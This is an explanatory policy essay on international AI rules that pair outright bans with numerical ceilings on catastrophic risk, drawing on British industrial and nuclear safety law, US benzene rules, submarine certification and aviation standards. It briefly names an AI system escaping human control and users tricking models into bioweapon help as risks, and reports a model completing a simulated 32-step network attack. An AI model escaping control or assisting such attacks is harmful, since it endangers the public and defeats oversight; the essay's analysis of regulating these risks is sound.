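# International AI limits that combine prohibitions with numerical ceilings on the remaining risk

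## What a hybrid limit is and why one might be wanted

A hybrid limit on artificial intelligence is an international rule that bans certain AI systems or activities and sets a maximum risk for those that stay legal. The risk in question is that of a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack that takes down a country's power and hospitals, or an AI system that escapes human control. Both parts of the rule have precedents outside AI. States ban biological weapons altogether, and aviation regulators let airliners fly only if the chance of a disastrous failure stays below a stated number.

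In its simplest form the limit sorts AI systems into three tiers:

- Forbidden systems. Nobody may build or run one, however low anyone estimates its risk to be.
- Systems under a ceiling. A developer may build and run one if the chance of catastrophe that remains after safeguards stays under a fixed number. For illustration, that might be one in a million per year for an event that kills a thousand people.
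- Exempt systems. These are too weak to cause harm on that scale, and nobody has to estimate their risk.

The closest published design to a hybrid limit has four tiers. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), a discussion paper by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others for the Canadian think tank CIGI, would leave systems of negligible risk alone and require licences for those of manageable risk. Systems of tolerable risk could exist only inside a joint international laboratory, and nobody could develop one of unacceptable risk until better safety methods brought the risk down. This ban depends on assessors' estimates of risk, so a lower estimate would move the same system to a tier where development is legal. A true hybrid limit would prohibit a system because of what it can do, or how people build or use it, however low its estimated risk.

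### Risk, ceilings, prohibitions and tripwires

Safety engineers use "risk" to mean the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product-safety standards. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 billion both give an expected loss of $100,000, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same problem. A rule about catastrophe is therefore better if it states severity and likelihood separately.

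A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen is less dangerous once its developer has trained it to refuse such requests, monitored its users and secured the model file against theft. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the risk before such safeguards inherent risk and the risk after them residual risk. A risk ceiling limits the residual risk by setting the highest permitted probability, or yearly frequency, of a harm of a stated size. In US aviation, for example, the ceiling for failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour.

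A prohibition, or red line, applies regardless of the estimated probability of harm. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, distinguishes bans on uses from bans on behaviours. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance restricts the people who deploy a system, though the system itself may be capable of it. A ban on assisting with biological weapons governs how the system is designed, since it must refuse even when a user instructs it to help or tries to trick it.

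A tripwire, which companies usually call a capability threshold, is a level of AI ability that triggers duties agreed in advance. If a model can do X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place or stop work. Reaching a tripwire does not break a rule, and the tripwire does not measure risk. Developers use tripwires because ability is easier to test than risk. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds for severe risks, and most thresholds in use are tripwires.

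### Compute, capability and risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three quantities on which a threshold can be set: training compute, model capabilities, and risk. For a model that might help criminals break into company networks, these would be the computing power used to train it, its ability to help with break-ins, and the risk of harm from them.

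A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Developers can forecast this figure early, and it is fairly easy to measure. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". But training compute is only a rough indicator of what a model can do, and a weaker one of how people will use it. Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

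Evaluators measure a model's capability by putting it in a simulated corporate network and seeing how far it gets. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the results of one such test, a 32-step attack. No model from before 2026 completed it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

The risk is the extra damage that attackers do in a year because they have the model. Anterola and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the cost of a successful attack, then subtracting the same product for a world without AI. The result depends heavily on who can use the model. In their illustrative figures, keeping the added damage under $1 billion a year would require cutting effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release gives. The same model, with the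 same test score, can therefore exceed a ceiling if it is released publicly but stay under it if users are tightly vetted.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. Koessler and colleagues consider risk the right basis for decisions in principle, but the hardest to estimate reliably. For now, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set them.

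A prohibition can apply to compute, to a capability, or to a use that cannot be measured on any scale, whereas a ceiling, in the strict sense, can apply only to risk.

### What a ban leaves unmeasured

The plainest proposed prohibition is on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the most capable humans in most or all domains. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reproduces a draft treaty article under which each party "shall not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" such a system by any means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a hard prohibition on training above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less compute than developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025.

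Neither prohibition gives a figure for how dangerous the AI systems that remain legal would be. The compute limit rests on a judgement about how much hardware appears safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and algorithms improve. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not even pause AI development, since better data and methods would continue to produce more capable models under the same cap. The danger from legal systems could therefore grow year after year even if every state complied.

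One response is to lower the threshold and revise it often. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals in which regulation would begin at compute levels ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. If the threshold marks a ban, lowering it also prohibits more systems that would have been harmless and useful, and still leaves the risk from permitted systems unmeasured. A ban would probably have to be very broad to make everything below the threshold safe.

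### What a number alone depends on

A pure ceiling, by contrast, covers every system, but it is only as good as the risk estimates compared with it. CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* urged governments to help develop standard risk thresholds for advanced AI, but nobody yet knows how to measure that risk well.

Anterola and colleagues had the most to work with in the cyber domain, but even there the starting figure is in doubt. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. An early 2026 estimate of worldwide damage is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The added damage in their calculation scales with this baseline. The requirement to cut access to 1.5% of the public level is based on the $500 billion estimate, and the same calculation with the FBI figure would allow about 45%.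 Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound and warn against calibrating to it, but a developer eager to release a model would have a reason to prefer it. Koessler and colleagues worry about this incentive to produce low estimates.

Numerical limits are harder to justify in other domains. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical threshold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes human extinction and permanent loss of control, and that each published probability is a subjective judgement.

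If assessors greatly underestimate a system's risk, it can exceed a numerical ceiling while appearing to meet it. For example, if the limit is one in a million per year and assessors estimate the risk at one in ten million, the system appears to be well within the limit. But if that estimate is too low by a factor of a hundred, the true risk is one in a hundred thousand, which is ten times the limit.

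*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al.) proposes gathering a reasonable range of risk estimates and letting the most cautious ones guide the decision. This works when the range is narrow, but if the estimates span several orders of magnitude, following the most cautious ones may rule out nearly everything, and the dispute shifts to which estimates count as reasonable.

### The case for combining them

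A hybrid limit uses each kind of rule for the cases that the other handles badly. The prohibition covers harms that would be irreversible and whose probability nobody can credibly estimate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal argument for acting in such cases, using Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to argue that the worst case can justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of the threat. For the remaining risks, where estimates are poor but possible, the ceiling requires developers to estimate the risk and reduce it. The prohibited class can then stay fairly small, because prohibition is not the only safeguard.

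Regulators in other industries already use both approaches. British industrial safety law sorts risks into three bands, and Touzet and colleagues found some mixture of fixed requirements and probability estimates in all five sectors they compared (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations). They argue that AI regulation should do the same. The precedent is encouraging but applies only partly to AI. Engineers can demonstrate that an airliner will still climb after losing an engine on take-off, but Touzet and colleagues accept that no one can give comparably hard guarantees for today's AI models, whose inner workings even their developers understand poorly.

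### Why the limit is international

American nuclear regulators assess the risk to individuals within one mile of a power plant and to the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit on AI may need no such boundary, because AI companies serve customers everywhere and the harm could occur anywhere in the world.

The risk one government permits falls largely on people it does not govern. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to frontier models before release. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that the order rejects mandatory licensing. People in Brazil and Kenya also bear whatever risk remains under that scheme, though they had no vote on it. The risks permitted under separate national ceilings would also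 add up. If ten states each allowed their developers a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a global catastrophe, everyone on Earth would face a chance of roughly one in 1,000 per year.

Scholefield and colleagues report two further reasons that researchers give. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require states to cooperate. And a state that fears falling behind its rivals may neglect safety unless those rivals accept the same rules.

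No treaty yet contains a hybrid limit for AI. Finke discusses even a simple compute cap as a hypothetical agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that UN talks on AI-powered weapons ended in November 2026 without a firm commitment.

It is also unclear whether prohibitions and numerical ceilings can work in one regime without undermining each other. To enforce a ban on a behaviour, regulators need developers to show that a system will never engage in it, and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that developers probably cannot show this for many current language models. They may be able to show only that the behaviour is very unlikely, and if regulators accept that, the ban has become a low numerical ceiling. Ceilings could also make prohibitions harder to adopt. At an expert meeting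 in December 2025, recorded in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), several participants argued that industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts could mean that some harms never get addressed. A government that has agreed to a numerical ceiling could likewise oppose any proposed prohibition by demanding that the risk be quantified first.

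## The three bands of risk in industrial safety law

Britain's three-band scheme grew out of a planning inquiry. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the proposal to build the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety, publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk workers and the public should have to tolerate. Many experts doubted that ordinary people could understand risk figures, and some thought discussing them would only stir up objections. HSE published the guidelines in 1988 as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* and revised them in 1992 after a second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to every industry HSE regulates.

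In the intolerable band, which HSE now calls "unacceptable", regulators rule out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue it. In the tolerable band, the activity may go ahead if the operator makes the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the broadly acceptable band, regulators do not usually ask for further risk reduction, but the operator still has a legal duty to take reasonable precautions.

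"Tolerable" is weaker than "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they are willing to live with it for the sake of some benefit and trust that someone is controlling it. They still expect the operator to reduce it where possible.

The bands combine three tests that regulators elsewhere often use separately, because HSE considered each one inadequate alone. A fixed limit for everyone reflects each person's right to protection, but regulators tend to enforce it by assuming the worst case, which can make safety very expensive for little gain. Weighing costs against benefits avoids that waste but sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. Requiring the best available technology ignores cost altogether, and would require furniture makers to work in clean rooms built to the standard of a drug factory. HSE's scheme applies the fixed limit in the top band, relies mainly on cost-benefit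 reasoning below it, and applies technical standards throughout.

### Where the figures came from

For workers, the intolerable band starts at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year. HSE chose this limit because it was about the highest risk that any large group of British workers already tolerated. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. For the public, HSE set the limit at 1 in 10,000 per year, which happened to match the average Briton's chance of dying in a traffic accident. The upper boundary of the broadly acceptable band is one in a million per year for both workers and the public, which is roughly the risk of electrocution at home. HSE reasoned that a risk this small does not worry people or change how they behave.

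These limits reflect the risks British people already tolerated, rather than the value of nuclear electricity or a theory of how much risk one person may impose on another. The method is hard to copy for AI because no society has knowingly lived with a measured chance of an AI catastrophe.

The upper limits seldom constrain anyone, and HSE itself says they "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in farming and forestry, 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 388,565 in services. Most of the pressure on operators comes from the duty to keep reducing risks inside the tolerable band.

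Limits on individual risk can also miss large accidents. A plant might expose each of a million neighbours to a tiny risk and still be able to kill thousands of them in one accident. HSE therefore uses a separate criterion for major industrial sites, under which a chance of more than 1 in 5,000 per year of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable. The figure comes from a study of the industrial plants on Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush at a sports ground.

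Inspectors of chemical plants needed figures for other sizes of accident. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations), since withdrawn, assumed that the tolerable frequency of an accident is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. On that assumption, accidents killing 100 or more people become intolerable above 1 in 10,000 per year, and accidents killing 1,000 or more above 1 in 100,000. Extending this assumption to a million deaths gives a limit of 1 in 100 million per year, but the judgement about Canvey Island is not evidence that people would tolerate that risk.

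A limit for each site also does not cap the total risk. In 1988 HSE suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme of modern reactors. By 1992 it had dropped this in favour of limits for single plants, even though it accepted that the risk from all plants together is what matters and that there must be some maximum number of reactors. It could not specify that number because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and companies would propose stations one at a time. AI regulators would face the same difficulty if they capped the risk of each system without knowing how many systems developers would build.

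### ALARP and gross disproportion

The duty to reduce risk is older than the bands. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as equivalent to ALARP. The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road.

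Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner escapes the duty only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice, so it is not enough for the sacrifice merely to exceed the benefits. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

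HSE interprets the judgment strictly. An employer cannot reject a safety measure for lack of money, because the test ignores what a particular firm can afford. Any savings from a measure are subtracted from its cost. If several measures pass the test, the employer must adopt the one that leaves the least risk, even when another is much cheaper and almost as good.

HSE has no formula for how large a disproportion must be before it is gross. The withdrawn guidance for chemical plants used the ratio of a measure's cost to its benefit. It assumed that operators in the tolerable band would have to accept ratios up to a limit of at least 1, and that this limit would rise with the risk. It mentioned a suggested maximum of 10, but HSE conceded that how the limit should rise was "still unclear".

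Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 3 in 100,000 chance of death per year. This is under the public limit of 1 in 10,000 but above 1 in a million, so the plant is in the tolerable band and its owner must look for improvements. A new shut-off system would reduce the risk by a third.

- The neighbours together face 0.03 expected deaths per year (1,000 × 3 in 100,000).
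- The system averts a third of these, 0.01 per year, or 0.2 over the plant's remaining 20 years.
- At £2 million per death averted, the benefit is £400,000.
- The system costs £1 million, so the ratio of cost to benefit is 2.5.

If owners must pay up to three times the benefit, this owner has to install the system. If the system cost £4 million, or 10 times the benefit, the owner could refuse. But if the limit were the suggested maximum of 10, the owner would have to install even the £4 million system, because its cost would be exactly at the limit.

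The risk estimate matters as much as the choice of ratio. If the true risk were ten times higher, the benefit would be £4 million, and the expensive system would pay for itself without any bias towards safety. The risk would also be 3 in 10,000 per year, which is over the public limit, so the plant should not be running in its present state. For a chemical plant, engineers can at least check the estimate against failure records for valves, pumps and tanks.

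### The nuclear regulator's paired levels

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates nuclear safety in Britain, turned HSE's boundaries into pairs of figures for different kinds of harm. The upper figure is the basic safety level, which marks the edge of the intolerable band. The lower figure was for years the basic safety objective, which marked the edge of the broadly acceptable band. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from July, gives the current figures for accidents. The table compares them with HSE's.

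| Harm | Regulator | Upper figure, per year | Lower figure, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | HSE | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a member of the public | HSE | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accident at one industrial site killing 50 or more | HSE | 1 in 5,000 | none given |
| Death of any one person from a nuclear accident | ONR | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Accidents at one nuclear site killing 100 or more | ONR | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

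ONR is much stricter about large accidents than HSE. HSE's criterion, scaled in proportion to the number of deaths, would allow one accident killing 100 or more people every 10,000 years, which is ten times as often as ONR's upper figure. ONR also counts people who would die of cancer years later.

For smaller accidents, ONR sets frequency thresholds that depend on the radiation dose. The basic safety level is once a year for accidents at a facility that would give someone outside the site a dose of 0.1 to 1 millisievert. For doses above 1,000 millisieverts, which can kill, it is 1 in 10,000 per year. Each tenfold increase in dose lowers the permitted frequency tenfold, and the lower threshold for each dose range is a hundredth of the upper one. Regulators could build a ceiling for AI in the same way, with a separate frequency for each size of harm.

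ONR and the industry have understood the lower figure differently. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results*, part of the safety case for the UK version of its EPR reactor, adopted design objectives that correspond to the basic safety objectives, so EDF used them as risk targets. (PSA is probabilistic safety analysis, which calculates accident frequencies from the failure rates of components and people.) In the new draft the objectives become "regulatory focus levels". ONR (2026) explains that these mark the point at which inspectors stop asking for improvements and are not targets for operators. ONR also proposes to raise some of the figures for routine exposure, including the one for people outside a site, which would go from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. A treaty that set a second figure below its ceiling would have to make clear whether developers should aim for it or inspectors should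 just stop asking for improvements there.

### The American benzene rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a similar structure after a court ruling. In a 1987 case about vinyl chloride, a federal appeals court held that the agency had to decide, without considering cost, what level of a hazardous air pollutant was safe. Only then could it consider cost, when deciding how far below that level to set the limit. The EPA applied this approach in a 1989 rule on benzene, which causes leukaemia.

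In the rule's first step, the EPA decides whether the risk to the most exposed person is acceptable, without considering a plant's costs. It presumes that a lifetime cancer risk above about 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. In the second step, it adds an "ample margin of safety" by trying to bring as many people as possible below a lifetime risk of 1 in a million, taking cost and technical feasibility into account.

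The EPA's figures are numerically the same as HSE's limits for the public, but the EPA's cover a 70-year lifetime and HSE's cover a single year. A risk of 1 in 10,000 over 70 years is about 1.4 in a million per year, so the EPA's ceiling is about 70 times stricter. An AI treaty that gave a probability without a time period would invite the same confusion on a much larger scale.

For radioactive materials, asbestos and lead, British regulators also first set an exposure limit that no employer may exceed, then require each employer to reduce exposure further wherever reasonably practicable. HSE says an employer must meet mandatory requirements such as these limits even if doing so would put it out of business.

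### How firm is the top band?

The intolerable band is mostly a ceiling on risk rather than a list of forbidden activities, so it is a poor model for the prohibited tier of an AI limit. A nuclear station that exposes its neighbours to a 1 in 5,000 chance of death per year is intolerable, but the same station would be tolerable if better containment reduced that chance to 1 in 50,000. An operator can therefore get out of the band by reducing the risk or by producing a lower estimate of it.

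HSE does have a few true bans. Regulations in 1967 prohibited 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that passes readily into the air, because nobody could be confident of controlling workers' exposure. People under 18 may not do certain jobs in lead smelting and battery making, mainly because the public objects. HSE also places such activities in the top band, without relying on a figure, when no known measure would reliably control the hazard or when society refuses to accept it even though experts are satisfied. HSE says such cases are rare.

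These bans are a better precedent for an AI red line than the 1 in 1,000 figure. HSE also recognises that society may reject a hazard because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood", which is close to the argument for banning superintelligence. But none of the bans HSE gives as examples rests on that ground alone.

The figures that bound the top band are also mostly guidance. HSE calls its criteria "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense", and ONR tells inspectors that its risk framework "has no legal status". The law itself imposes a duty to do what is reasonably practicable and sets binding limits on what an inspector can measure, such as a worker's radiation dose or the concentration of a chemical in the air. An inspector can read a dose off a worker's badge, but has to argue with the operator about the probability of an explosion. A similar division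 may suit AI, with binding limits on what inspectors can measure and guideline figures for probabilities.

Enforcement was weakest for the largest accidents. According to the withdrawn guidance for chemical plants, HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks, where many people might die at once but no individual faced a high risk. Operators were to take cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily. A limit on catastrophic AI risk mainly concerns societal risk, the area where the British precedent offers least support.

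HSE lets an activity stay in the intolerable band for "exceptional reasons", such as a rescue in which emergency crews may run a very high risk for a short time to save lives. It adds that people may tolerate different risks in peace and war. ONR makes an exception for old nuclear plants that no longer meet modern standards. An operator may keep running such a plant above the basic safety level if it can show that no reasonably practicable measure would reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it as soon as it can. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting the plant.

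There are good reasons for such flexibility. Cleaning up an old nuclear building may require breaking into its containment, which temporarily raises the risk, but leaving the building to decay could be worse. Operators might also abuse the allowance, and ONR warns inspectors about those who repeatedly extend a period of high risk because they have not finished the work that would end it. The danger of abuse is greater in an international agreement, since there may be no regulator above the parties to judge their excuses. A government that feared losing an AI race could easily describe its own project as exceptional.

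### Misused figures, and why good practice comes first

Engineers who design safety systems complain that companies apply HSE's figures inconsistently. The most common difficulty is that the limits cover all the hazards a person faces at work, whereas an engineer usually designs protection against one accident at a time. If a worker faces 20 separate hazards and the engineers allow each the full 1 in 1,000, the worker's total risk is about 1 in 50 per year. Each accident should therefore get only a share of the limit. A company that makes this share too large leaves its plant poorly protected, but making it too small means paying for elaborate shut-down systems that the plant does not need.

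Averages can also hide risk. The Hinkley Point inquiry proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for the average worker at a nuclear station. HSE declined to make this a standard because a company could change the average by counting temporary staff or people who never go near radiation. Instead, it assesses risk for hypothetical people, such as someone who works exactly 40 hours a week beside the hazard. This stops an employer from making a dangerous job look safe by replacing the workers every few months. For similar reasons, ONR does not let operators justify a dangerous month solely by averaging its risk over a longer period.

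Calculated risks are also less precise than they look. HSE advised readers not to take a figure such as one in a million literally, since nobody can be certain that the engineers have thought of everything. For a well-designed nuclear station, it judged that human error and other factors missing from the calculation would raise the chance of a large release by less than a factor of ten. It was more cautious about software, because testers cannot try every combination of inputs to a complex program. In 1992 HSE thought nobody could justify claiming that a computer-based safety system would fail less than about once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Designers therefore had to back up the computer with a simpler, hard-wired system.

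The regulators' main answer to these problems is that good practice comes before calculation. HSE expects operators to adopt recognised precautions whatever their own risk estimates may be. If good practice puts a guard on a machine, the guard must be there even when someone uses the machine for only a minute. Approved codes, official guidance and industry standards are the usual sources. Most of HSE's judgements probably consist of comparing what a company does with such a source, and for everyday hazards explicit estimates of risk are rarely necessary. (Nuclear and aviation regulators go further, with pass-or-fail requirements that a design must meet however unlikely the failure.)

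I think this is the hardest part of the scheme to transfer to AI.

Good practice builds up over decades of operation and accidents, and developers of the most capable AI systems have had only a few years. Where good practice is missing or inadequate, HSE relies on explicit risk assessment, so regulating AI would depend heavily on calculations that British inspectors mostly avoid. When the likelihood of a hazard is very uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and decides on the basis of the consequences alone. Applying this procedure to an AI system that might escape human control would lead towards a ban or very strict safeguards, whatever probability the developer had estimated.

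### The dispute over "reasonably practicable"

Critics in both countries now challenge the duty to keep reducing risk. In Britain, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government set up to review nuclear regulation, reported that the way operators and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds cost and delay. In its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), it argued that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define the national standard for tolerable risk. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, pointed out that changing the test of gross disproportion would have consequences well beyond the nuclear industry.

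The government agreed to much of this. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* reports that the government plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and asked an expert panel to examine by June 2026 how the nuclear sector applies the three bands. In late July, ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings and said it would update its risk framework once it had them.

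The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes to drop the duty altogether. For 50 years its standard of "as low as reasonably achievable" has required the industry to keep radiation exposure below the legal limits where possible. In *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, Brumfiel (2026) reports that the change is part of the Trump administration's effort to revive nuclear energy, partly to power data centres for AI. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Brumfiel that the idea behind the standard was fair, but that in practice it forced companies into ever stricter measures and nobody could be sure what counted as reasonable. The limits would remain, though some workers could exceed the usual exposure in special circumstances. An operator that kept exposures just under a limit would no longer have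 to show why it could not reduce them further.

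## Absolute rules and probability limits in the same regime

Some regimes combine risk limits like Britain's with rules that apply however low the estimated risk is. A nuclear reactor must be able to cool its core after a major coolant pipe breaks, even if its owner can show that such a break is extremely unlikely. Touzet and colleagues found this combination in all five industries they studied, but the balance between the two varies widely.

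Nuclear power and aviation start from fixed requirements and use probabilities to examine everything else. Banks start from probabilities, working mostly with figures such as value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should stay below on, say, 95% of days. Regulators then add fixed requirements in the form of stress tests, in which a bank must survive a severe recession that the regulators specify in advance. Submarine operators rely almost entirely on fixed requirements.

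Cybersecurity is the weakest of the five examples because its widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System contains no prohibitions. It rates the severity of a software flaw, largely without regard to how likely anyone is to exploit it.

### How the two kinds of analysis work

In a deterministic safety analysis, engineers check whether a design survives a short list of accidents. For a broken coolant pipe in a reactor, they work as follows:

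1. They assume that the pipe breaks at the worst possible moment, that the operators react slowly, and that the most important piece of safety equipment fails at the same time.
2. They use physical laws or tests to work out what happens next, such as how hot the fuel gets.
3. They compare the result with a fixed limit, such as a maximum fuel temperature.

The design passes or fails. The chance of the pipe breaking never enters the calculation.

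A probabilistic safety analysis covers far more accidents, sometimes thousands, and uses realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones:

1. Engineers list the events that could start an accident and estimate how often each one happens.
2. For each event they draw an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works or fails.
3. For each safety system they draw a fault tree, which traces a failure of the system back to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They take the probabilities from operating records, tests and expert judgement.
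4. They multiply the probabilities along each branch, then add up all the branches that end in harm.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, emergency cooling fails once in 1,000 times it is needed, and the containment building then fails to hold the radiation one time in 100. This sequence damages the core once in 10 million years and releases radiation once in a billion years. The regulator compares the total for all sequences with a numerical limit.

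The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply probabilistic analysis systematically to nuclear power. Four years later, several equipment failures and human errors combined to cause the accident at Three Mile Island. Deterministic analysis had struggled to predict accidents of that kind because engineers studied a few severe failures rather than the many ways smaller ones could interact. Probabilistic analysis handles such combinations well, but its results are only as accurate as the probabilities engineers put in. The pessimistic assumptions of deterministic analysis give some protection if those probabilities are wrong.

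Likelihood still has some influence on a deterministic analysis, because engineers list and test only the accidents they consider credible. Touzet and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to draw up a complete and stable list for AI, since people can use one model in countless settings and new abilities can emerge unexpectedly.

### Submarines certified without probabilities

The submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The US Navy responded with a certification programme called SUBSAFE. *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* (Eccles, 2013) gives its purpose as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover if water gets in.

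To certify a submarine, the Navy requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing. This evidence can include a demonstration of the hull's strength at a given depth and records that trace the origin of its materials. Without it, the Navy has no basis for certifying the submarine, however skilled the people who did the work. The Navy does not accept probability estimates because, as Touzet and colleagues report, nobody can verify them.

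Simple arithmetic supports the Navy's position. Suppose a navy operates 100 submarines for 50 years, or 5,000 submarine-years, and loses none. A navy with a true risk of 1 in 1,700 per submarine per year would still have about a 5% chance of achieving that record. To show with the same confidence that the risk was as low as one in a million, the navy would need 3 million submarine-years without a loss.

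The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE, according to Navy testimony published by SpaceRef. The only American submarine lost since 1963 was USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. It was not certified, but the evidence suggests that it sank for reasons SUBSAFE would not have addressed, so its loss is a poor test of the programme. SUBSAFE covers a narrow danger. The Navy knows how water gets into a submarine and can inspect the parts that keep it out.

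The U.S. Navy has extended the approach to software. Its slides describe a similar programme, with requirements dating from 2004, for submarines that crews steer through computers.

Submarine engineers use probabilities for new technology that has no track record. Touzet and colleagues cite a study that estimated how likely new lithium-ion batteries were to cause fires, to help improve the design. Most frontier AI systems also lack a track record, so an AI regulator that followed the submarine model would have to use probabilities much more often than the Navy does.

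### One in a billion, and no single failure

Aviation regulators combine the two kinds of rule most explicitly. Under the US certification rule for large aircraft, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a catastrophic failure "must be extremely improbable" and "must not result from a single failure". European guidance, as quoted by the training company Sassofia (2024), has the same two parts. It defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and tells engineers to assume that any single component could fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability".

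Nobody can confirm a failure rate of one in a billion per flight hour by testing alone, because that would take about 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. But engineers can measure the failure rates of separate parts and multiply them.

Suppose an aircraft would crash if it lost one of its control systems, and the manufacturer is choosing between two designs for that system. The first has a single control unit, which engineers expect to fail once in 10 billion hours. The second has two independent units, either of which can control the aircraft alone, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. On a one-hour flight, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 100,000, which is also 1 in 10 billion. Both designs therefore meet the numerical limit.

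Now suppose the engineers missed a manufacturing flaw that makes a unit fail once in 1,000 hours. The table gives the chance of losing the whole system per flight hour.

| Situation | One unit | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' estimates are right | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| One unit has the flaw | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Both units have the flaw but fail independently | does not apply | 1 in a million |
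| Both units have the flaw and always fail together | does not apply | 1 in 1,000 |

If one unit is flawed, both designs exceed the limit of one in a billion, the first by a factor of a million and the second by a factor of ten. An airline whose fleet flies 1,000 hours a day would lose about one aircraft a day with the first design. With the second, a unit would fail about once a day while the other kept working, and the airline would expect a crash only once in 270 years, so its engineers would have plenty of time to find the flaw. The single-failure rule forbids the first design, however low its estimated failure rate.

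The numerical limit is still necessary. Two units that each fail once in 100 hours satisfy the single-failure rule, but on a one-hour flight the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the limit.

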